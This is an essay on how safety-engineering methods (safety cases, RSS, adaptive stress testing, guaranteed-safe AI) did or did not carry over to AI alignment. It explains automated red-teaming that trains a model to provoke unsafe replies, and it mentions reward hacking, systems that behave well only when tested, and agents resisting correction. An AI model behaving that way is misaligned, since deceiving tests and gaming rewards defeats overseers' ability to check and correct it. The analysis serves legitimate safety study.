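Alignment researchers adopted part of the safety case method. Bloomfield's work on autonomous vehicles had a documented influence on how they break a broad claim into narrow ones and write down what could defeat each. They adopted much less of the work that safety engineers do before writing the argument, such as identifying hazards and turning them into design requirements. Perhaps this is because people learn hazard analysis on the job, which makes it harder to pick up from a paper than a template is.

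The institutions behind safety cases have hardly carried over to AI. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another company officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, then send it to the board and a separate trust. The board and trust must approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that rival models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. Anthropic describes these reviews as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

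Safety engineers now need safety cases from AI developers in turn. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose robots work beside people and which wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The company has to make a safety case for its robots and would like to build on one from the agent's developer, as it might with any other critical component. Frontier AI developers do not currently supply such cases to their customers, so a carmaker or hospital that builds on a frontier model has the same gap in its own safety case.

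## Formal safety rules and automated search for failures

Road tests alone cannot show that a very rare accident is rare enough. Engineers at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company then owned by Intel, made this argument about self-driving cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour, and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. A company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars were that safe, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts one version's crashes may still miss an odd manoeuvre by the next version that confuses human drivers.

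Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a proposed set of driving rules whose consequences can be proved. The rules are an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it cannot see well, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

### A formula for following distance

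To apply the rule about hitting from behind, RSS calculates the smallest safe gap between a rear car travelling at speed v_r and a front car travelling at v_f:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration before responding, b_min is its minimum braking afterwards, and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. Mobileye wanted regulators to set these values. Suppose they choose 0.5 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max, and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

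| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car at steady speed while it responds | 10 m |
| Extra distance if it accelerates meanwhile | 0.25 m |
| Rear car braking from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s, subtracted | −25 m |
| **Safe gap** | **40.4 m** |

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b_min once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that the rear car then never hits the front one. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, it either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision. When several cars are nearby, the rear car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest.

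The proof guarantees that a car following the rules will not cause an accident, and that nobody will crash if everyone follows them. A car following the rules can still be hit, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbour swerves into it. The guarantee also depends on the values chosen. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 45.4 metres, and a rear car keeping the shorter gap calculated for 8 m/s² hits it at about 23 km/h in the worst case. If regulators allowed for arbitrarily hard braking, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, which in the example means keeping a gap of 65 metres.

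Other researchers have since made the rules more formal. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that nobody could derive the rules' logical consequences because Mobileye had not stated them in formal logic. The paper restates them as obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that the rules prevent collisions between cars travelling along a lane.

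### What the proof assumes about perception

The formula works only if the car measures speeds and distances correctly. A car that failed to see a lorry crossing its path, as happened at Williston, could obey every rule and still drive into it. Mobileye's engineers therefore treated perception separately. They distinguished a "miss", in which the car takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from a "ghost", in which it sees a danger that is not there and may brake hard in front of the car behind.

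They proposed building three perception systems on different technologies and letting the majority decide. If each system makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p per hour, the probability that the majority is wrong in a given hour is at most 6cp², where c measures how much the systems tend to fail together and equals 1 if their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, each system could make each kind of mistake once in 77,000 hours and the car would still meet the target of one error in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

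This is the same calculation as for the two emergency pumps in a nuclear plant, and it has the same weakness. If c is 100, the combined error rate is 100 times higher. Mobileye argues that c is low because sensors have different faults. Bad weather can make a camera miss an object, while it makes a laser sensor detect objects that aren't there. This argument is plausible for fog but less convincing for an unfamiliar object, which could make several systems fail at once if their engineers trained them all on similar roads. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, cites a later version that allows for uncertain perception.

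### Mobileye's account of alignment

Three years later, the same engineers wrote about alignment in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020). They imagine a fleet of cars that learns from a reward for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and moving smoothly. One day the cars all stop, wait for their passengers to get out, lock the doors and drive off empty at exactly the speed limit, because the reward didn't include letting people use the service.

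They complain that alignment researchers' definitions of misalignment are too broad. If self-driving cars put drivers out of work and riots follow, the usual definition would count this as misalignment, although any new technology can have such effects. They separate "strategic" misalignment, in which a system changes the world to raise its reward while it is learning, from "agnostic" misalignment, in which harm follows later as a side effect.

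Their two main results concern the strategic kind:

- A system that only learns from a fixed collection of data is not strategic, because its answers do not affect which examples it sees.
- If a system learns in a simulator, people can check it by watching samples of its behaviour. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 is harmful, they need to watch about 3,000 runs and find nothing wrong.

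The second result assumes that a person can recognise harm when they see it. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may fail, for example if a chatbot makes people happy by gradually making them less intelligent. It concludes that reinforcement learning in the real world is not safe.

Mobileye's definition also leaves out goal misgeneralization, because it treats any harm outside the simulator as either a side effect or misuse. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent play 3,000 of its training levels would have approved of the agent.

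The paper is a clear case of self-driving car engineers taking up a question from alignment. It cites the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions, and work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Evidence that self-driving research influenced alignment is harder to find. The 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, described below, has closely related aims but cites neither of the Mobileye papers, though we can't tell from one reference list whether other alignment researchers used them.

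### Searching for the likeliest failure

Another driver can always swerve into a car's path, so a search for any possible crash will find many that hardly ever happen. RSS deals with this by classing some behaviour as unreasonable, while adaptive stress testing ranks failures by how likely they are. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the method and describes its use on ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, a co-author, had helped develop the method.

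It works as follows:

1. A simulator runs the system among random disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors.
2. A search program chooses the disturbances instead of leaving them to chance.
3. The program earns a reward if the system fails. At each step, it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is a larger penalty for unlikely disturbances.
4. Over many runs, it learns which choices lead to likely failures.

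Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian in two different runs. In the first, three sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. In the second, the pedestrian does something with a probability of one in a million. The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to −6.9 in the first run and −13.8 in the second, so the program scores the sensor errors higher, as they are a thousand times as likely.

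The search needs no knowledge of how the system works internally. For ACAS X, it controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators, and it counted a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020). Lee and his co-authors tested encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also looked for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not, and reported their findings to the developers. Moss, Lee and colleagues applied the method to flight-management software in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) and found more failures, and more likely ones, than with the methods they compared it to. Kochenderfer, Lee and two others applied the method to self-driving cars in 2018.

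A formal proof covers every case in its model, but the model usually has to be simplified. Stress testing can use a detailed simulator, but as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes, it gives no guarantee, because the search may miss a failure.

### From aircraft to language models

Kochenderfer's group brought stress testing to language models in 2024. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained one language model to continue an ordinary Reddit conversation in a way that leads a second model to write something unsafe. The attacking model's reward for a prompt is

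α U(reply) + ζ U(prompt and reply) + γ log p(prompt) / length

where U is a score between 0 and 1 from Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects unsafe text, p is the probability that the second model would itself have written the prompt, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The last term comes from stress testing: it makes the attacker look for likely prompts as well as effective ones.

The table gives results for attacks on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Lower perplexity means a likelier prompt.

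| Source of the prompts | Replies judged unsafe | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to cause toxic replies | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| People trying to provoke unsafe replies | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained copy of Llama | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter succeeded about five times as often as the next best method, with prompts nearly as likely as that method's. But Llama Guard's scores were used both to train the attacker and to measure its success, so some of the advantage may come from learning what this classifier flags. The Llama model under attack also lacked the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about products in use.

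The researchers then used the attacks to train GPT-2, an old and small model, to be safer. They report that unsafe output in GPT-2's own replies fell by 45% on average. The score for the whole conversation, which includes the attacker's words, fell by only 12% to 15%.

When adaptive stress testing is used in an aircraft simulator, its probabilities describe wind, sensors and pilots. ASTPrompter instead uses the probability that a language model would write a given prompt, which may differ a good deal from the probability that a user would type it. Finding the most likely failure in actual use would require a model of the users.

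### Red teaming in the AI laboratories

AI laboratories already had a similar practice, called red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. In 2022 Ethan Perez, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to attack another, and Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a large study of attacks by people. According to *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), Perez and his co-authors treated the search for attacks as a reinforcement-learning problem, as researchers do in stress testing.

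The usual difference is the reward. Red teamers mainly reward harm, and an attacker trained that way may find one strange trick and repeat it. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, raised the share of toxic output from under 1% to an average of 31%, but only with an added reward for variety. Without that added reward, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew toxic output.

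Red teamers now want natural-sounding prompts too, but their reason is that a simple filter can block unnatural ones, as *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* explains. Kochenderfer's group shares that concern, but it originally developed its method to find the failures that will happen most often.

ASTPrompter, which Hardy and colleagues published in 2024, cites both 2022 papers and refers to Ganguli's when it uses an untrained model as a baseline. Stress testing therefore reached language models by a documented route, through a researcher who worked on aircraft, cars and language models, but it arrived after the laboratories had begun automated red teaming.

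### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that neither red teaming nor any other testing is enough for very capable systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, they write, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about.
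- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

RSS has the same form on a small scale. Its world model consists of cars with limited acceleration and braking, its specification is that a car must not cause a collision, and its proof by induction serves as the verifier.

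A guarantee of this kind weakens over time if the world model can be wrong. Suppose the chance of an error in the model is at most one in 10,000 at each step. If the verifier has proved a system safe for 1,000 steps, the probability that it is actually safe over those steps is at least 90%. For 10,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37%.

Several of the 17 co-authors came from vehicle or control-system safety. Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, one of the core authors, had helped create Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes, and test self-driving cars with it. In 2016 he had written about verifying AI with Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, whose earlier work on reachability Amodei and colleagues used. Clark Barrett of Stanford had worked with Kochenderfer on proofs about neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon had developed faster ways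 to find rare failures of automated vehicles. Barrett and Zhao were contributing authors, and how much they shaped the proposal is unclear from the author list alone.

The driving example shows this influence more directly. It takes its specification from "rulebooks", a method for ranking the rules a car should follow when it cannot obey them all, which Andrea Censi and colleagues published at a robotics conference in 2019. It suggests Scenic for the world model. It also requires a monitor that checks whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for, and a backup system with a shorter list of rules for when it is not.

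The medical example is much less detailed. Its specification is that the system should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which is what a doctor wants but includes no property that a verifier could prove.

### Specifying harm

The main objection is that nobody can write a formula for harmful advice like the one for safe following distance, which depends on two speeds and four agreed limits. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything in the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

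An appendix gives a definition of harm based on work by Joseph Halpern, another co-author. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to leave a secure job, and a year later the person is poorer but happier. To apply the definition, an engineer has to put a value on that outcome, choose a default, and know what would have happened otherwise. People may disagree about each of these, and the definition makes those disagreements explicit but doesn't settle them.

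Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other replies, specifying the safety of a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For a car, engineers can define a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like. This works well because a collision is a physical event, but bad advice often leads to no comparable event that everyone would recognise.

Another reply is to use a neural network to represent the difficult concepts in a logical specification. The proof would then be only as reliable as the network. Llama Guard is such a network, and Hardy and colleagues note that it classifies the text without considering the social setting or the people involved. An AI system that searched hard for permitted actions could also find actions the network wrongly accepts, which would be another case of reward hacking.

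They also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. But a flawed specification does more harm when a method promises a guarantee, because people may trust the proof and stop looking for problems.

Their most convincing reply is to start with narrower tasks. Developers could prove that translated software behaves like the original, that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser will not make listed pathogens. These guarantees would be useful even if nobody managed to define what counts as harm in a conversation.

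By 2026, Feakins and colleagues, the York critics of alignment safety cases, had cited the proposal as part of a growing body of work that applies methods from safety-critical industries to frontier AI.

Technical progress since 2024 has been most visible in finding proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees took a great deal of specialised labour even for fairly simple software, and hoped that AI would take over much of the work. That hope looks much more reasonable now, because by late 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. This progress helps less with the specification, because people still have to judge whether the definition of harm that a proof starts from is right.

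## Why some ideas crossed and others did not

Alignment researchers adopted the safety case from older industries but made little use of decades of research on inattentive operators. People who study or work in these fields have suggested four reasons why an idea might fail to cross: alignment researchers must plan for a system that works against them, they study different machines, they work in separate institutions, and they lack the regulators and accident records that driving and medicine have. Few of them were trying to explain what happened to ideas from cars and hospitals in particular. But each reason implies a different pattern of borrowing, so the historical record can support or weaken it.

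### Systems that may work against their overseers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this explanation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (a university web page reposts the passage as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*). In his story, driverless cars have fewer accidents as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Developers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, see it behave well and release it. But the system had cooperated only because it was still weak. Bostrom adds that such a system might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that investigators draw the wrong conclusion and trust its successor more. That would undermine accident investigation, from which safety engineers have learned a great deal.

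The same worry applies to testing. If a car part fails once in 100 uses, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 clean tests are good evidence that the part fails less often than that. But a system that can detect tests and misbehaves only outside them will pass all 300. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, engineers of highly reliable systems largely do not face this problem, and a pass may even be evidence of deception. That is true only if deceptive systems pass more often than honest ones, but if both always pass, engineers still can't use the test to tell them apart.

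Google DeepMind uses this difference to divide the work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In misuse, a user intends the harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not want. In a mistake, the system did not know that harm would follow, perhaps because it had a patient's digital records but not what the clinicians had told one another aloud. Google DeepMind expects existing practice, including safety engineering, to deal with most mistakes. It leaves them out of its plan because they seem much less likely to cause severe harm. It does not count a self-driving car crash as severe harm, since human drivers already have fatal crashes regularly. For misalignment, it draws on computer security instead, and proposes treating the model like an untrusted employee by limiting its access and logging its actions.

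The line between a mistake and misalignment is less clear than this suggests. Google DeepMind counts a system as "knowing" anything contained in the system or its training process, and it gives software that unfairly rejects loan applicants from minority groups as an example of misalignment. By that standard, a pneumonia detector that relied on which hospital took the X-ray would probably be misaligned too, although nobody thinks it was deliberately deceptive. The company also kept using ideas from safety engineering when it turned to security, since the same document uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case.

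If the possibility of an opponent explains which ideas crossed, we would expect alignment researchers to have borrowed freely for failures that nobody intends, such as errors on noisy inputs. We would also expect them to have rejected or heavily altered methods that assume good test results can be taken at face value or that safeguards fail independently. To deal with deception, they would have turned to computer security or devised something new. Evidence that they also ignored good methods for ordinary mistakes they were trying to prevent would count against this explanation.

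### Methods built for other machines

Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect older safety methods to carry over to machine learning, partly because neural networks are hard to read and repair. They also pointed out that engineers test networks on individual cases, which gives only limited evidence of how completely a system handles its task. Networks can also develop abilities that nobody planned.

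This argument separates machine learning from ordinary software, but a car's perception system also uses machine learning, so the argument doesn't by itself explain why a method might work on a car but not on a language model. The most likely explanation is that a road-sign classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, whereas a language model can write anything. *Epistemic Norms* makes the related point that no finite set of tests can establish how often capable systems fail, because the range of their possible inputs and outputs is unlimited. But public roads also produce endless new situations, so the difference may be one of degree.

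Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers discussed these problems in April 2024 at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Philip Koopman, main author of the self-driving standard UL 4600, was one of the organisers. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that the two communities had taken diverging approaches, and that events had shown that better algorithms alone would not make autonomous systems safe. The seminar was about cars, drones and robots, so the split existed within driving research itself. Alignment researchers who came from machine learning may simply have started with that field's approach.

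One discussion at the seminar came close to the view of Hendrycks and colleagues. For ordinary components, engineers have a fault model, a tested theory of how a component fails. For example, they know that metal weakens under repeated load, so they inspect it for cracks. Nobody has such a theory for a trained network. The participants concluded that this limits networks to jobs where the consequences of failure are acceptable, and that engineers should learn from those jobs.

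The safety engineers' answer, which came out of another discussion, was that safety is a property of the whole system. Using a network for one component should therefore not radically change how engineers make the system safe, though they need new ways to connect safety requirements to training data. If a hospital uses a network to recommend drug doses, for example, engineers may be unable to explain its recommendations, but they can build a pump that never delivers more than a fixed maximum. Participants thought that guarding a network with conventional parts was a way to gain confidence in it, but that this sacrifices much of the network's ability to handle new situations.

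The answer is persuasive for drug doses but less so for a chatbot that gives advice, because engineers would have to decide which advice to block. It works better for an AI agent, whose permissions they can limit. Feakins and colleagues take a similar position, arguing that lessons from safety engineering still apply to the most capable models.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, go further and describe AI safety as a natural extension of earlier work on safe technology. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works and kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as agents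 that resist correction or bypass their reward signals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare research on robust classifiers with reliability engineering, and research on safe learning agents with control theory.

These comparisons suggest that much AI safety research deals with familiar problems, but they don't suggest that anyone borrowed the solutions. The sample also represents alignment research poorly. A search for "robust" finds many ordinary papers on classifiers, which may be why noise came first. The review excluded forum posts and papers whose contribution was specific to one application, so it leaves out much alignment work and much of the research on cars and medicine.

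If some ideas failed to cross because the fields worked with different kinds of models, then ideas that don't depend on how a model works, such as ways of organising a safety argument, should have crossed unchanged. Techniques that need a fixed list of answers or a small network should have crossed only after researchers reworked them, or not at all. Borrowing should also have become harder when alignment researchers turned to language models, and easier again once carmakers and hospitals began using them too.

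### Separate institutions

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives a sociological account of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from the study of existential risk, from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations, and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A computer science student who takes the path Ahmed and colleagues imagine, joining a campus group, reading *Superintelligence*, following the forums and then taking a job building language models, might never meet a safety engineer.

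Accounts of the field's origins differ. Roytburg traces AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concerns the 2016 agenda turned into research problems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also includes safety engineering among the field's origins, but says the field at first concentrated on alignment and took up system safety only after criticism. If that is right, safety engineering was available from the start but had little influence on early AI safety research.

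AI safety researchers also had few venues where outsiders could meet them. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that the field had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at larger meetings. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reported that there was still no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety.

Some of the separation between fields was by choice. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, who co-wrote the CoinRun paper, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they didn't know how to write such papers, didn't want to, and were too busy. Others found conferences too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said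 a three-month wait at the frontier of AI was like three years elsewhere.

Funding follows a similar pattern. In roughly two years from January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has close ties to effective altruism, gave more than $205 million to groups working on the effects of advanced AI. Donors from the same circle support the main programmes that train alignment researchers, and applications to one of them, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which if anything makes Transformer's criticism more credible. But a funder can also connect fields. Under its earlier name, Coefficient Giving helped pay for the Berkeley research on teaching robots through comparisons.

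Separation may lead to duplicated work. Language-processing researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in academic venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn of the same problem when AI ethics and AI safety researchers share venues but talk past one another. They classified 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and found that 95.4% were "disengaged" from the other field.

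The divide may be less deliberate than that figure suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on noisy images may have no reason to discuss ethics. A language model scored the papers, and its scores at first agreed only modestly with the researchers' own. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, but the revised scores were no longer an independent check on the model.

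In their data, moral reasoning came up in 31% of the papers that tried to bridge the two fields, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attack, but 20% of the disengaged ones did. Contact between fields therefore seems to depend on the subject. Researchers on self-driving cars and medical AI share alignment researchers' interest in robustness, so the pattern for those fields could easily be the reverse.

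The definition of AI safety can also keep researchers in different fields apart. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject a common narrower view that limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. On the narrower view, two teams could run similar robustness experiments, and only the team that connected its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. A team studying hospital scanners would have little reason to make that connection.

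Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They say that this view would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and that harm from autonomous agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Yet they think much existing research does count as safety engineering, such as anomaly detection and work on distribution shift, and they treat research on goal misgeneralization as a way of identifying hazards.

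Their practical case for the broad definition is weaker. They compare a community that ranks projects only by how much harm each is expected to prevent with communities that also restrict the subject or method. This setup almost guarantees that the first community does better. Real funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and a narrower definition might sometimes help them choose.

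If institutions explain which ideas crossed, ideas should have crossed where a researcher changed fields, an institute commissioned the work, or the fields shared publications, whether or not those ideas were the most useful. Alignment researchers should also have missed or reinvented equally good ideas that nobody brought to them. This is hard to test, partly because people with an unusual problem tend to set up their own venues, so separate institutions could be a result of different problems as well as a cause of lost ideas.

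### Rules and accident records

Troubitsyna and colleagues note that safety standards are based on best practice and the operating history of earlier systems. In commercial aviation, designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms* uses that figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers don't know how often AI systems fail, have no well-defined list of the ways they can fail, and study systems that keep changing.

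Much of that operating history came from accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the aviation saying that regulations are "written in blood", and argue that strong rules almost always follow a catastrophe. For most risks, Google DeepMind is willing to learn in a similar way, by releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. It considers this insufficient for harms that could seriously damage humanity, because developers could not safely wait for the first accident.

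The records for self-driving cars are less reliable than this contrast implies. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar discussed companies that drive a certain distance with a safety driver on board and then extrapolate to cars without one. The weather and traffic vary from drive to drive, and the company may change the software. The company may also argue that a particular crash doesn't count, or that the next version has fixed the cause.

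One proposal was to start from the claims in a strong safety case and update them with the driving record. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their car crashes once in 10 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it crashes once in a million. After 3 million miles without a crash, they should be about 99% confident in the lower crash rate. Alignment researchers could do the same calculation, but they would have little basis for the starting figures. The update would also mean little if a system behaved well only when it detected that it was being observed.

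An older industry's safety culture is hard to copy. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, warns against treating a safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. In a good safety culture, a junior pilot can override a senior one when safety requires it. An AI company could write a similar rule in a day, but its staff would probably not use it until they had seen someone do so without being punished.

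Anyone can read official crash investigations, and Raji and Dobbe did so when they compared alignment problems with real accidents. Missing records therefore can't fully explain why some ideas didn't cross into AI alignment.

If rules and records had the most influence on which ideas crossed, alignment researchers are likely to have adopted ideas that need only data and a computer. For ideas that need known failure rates, compulsory reporting or a regulator who can refuse permission, they are likely to have adopted either nothing or the documents without the enforcement. Borrowing is also likely to have increased after governments began to require AI companies to provide evidence of safety.

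### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes could have operated at once. Alignment researchers turned to language models in the same years that their funding and training programmes grew, so the dates alone are not enough to tell whether the machines or the institutions mattered more. It is more useful to look at ideas for which the explanations predict different outcomes. Two examples are near-miss reporting, in which pilots or nurses report accidents that almost happened, and majority voting among separately built components, which Mobileye proposed for a car's perception.

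| Possible reason | Near-miss reporting | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| The system may be an opponent | Works for mistakes, but a deceptive system would hide its near misses | Fails if the components collude |
| The machines are different | Should cross unchanged | Needs a new way to compare open-ended answers |
| Institutions are separate | Crosses only if someone brings it | Crosses only if someone brings it |
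| Rules and records are missing | Crosses once a regulator requires reports | Crosses, but nobody can calculate how safe the result is |

The most informative ideas are those that only one explanation predicts would fail to cross. Suppose a method suited language models, needed no accident data or regulator, and did not depend on the machine being honest. If alignment researchers still never used it, the most likely reason would be that the fields had separate institutions. If researchers from both fields instead worked on a method together for years and still could not make it work on language models, the more likely reason would be differences between the machines or the possibility of deception.
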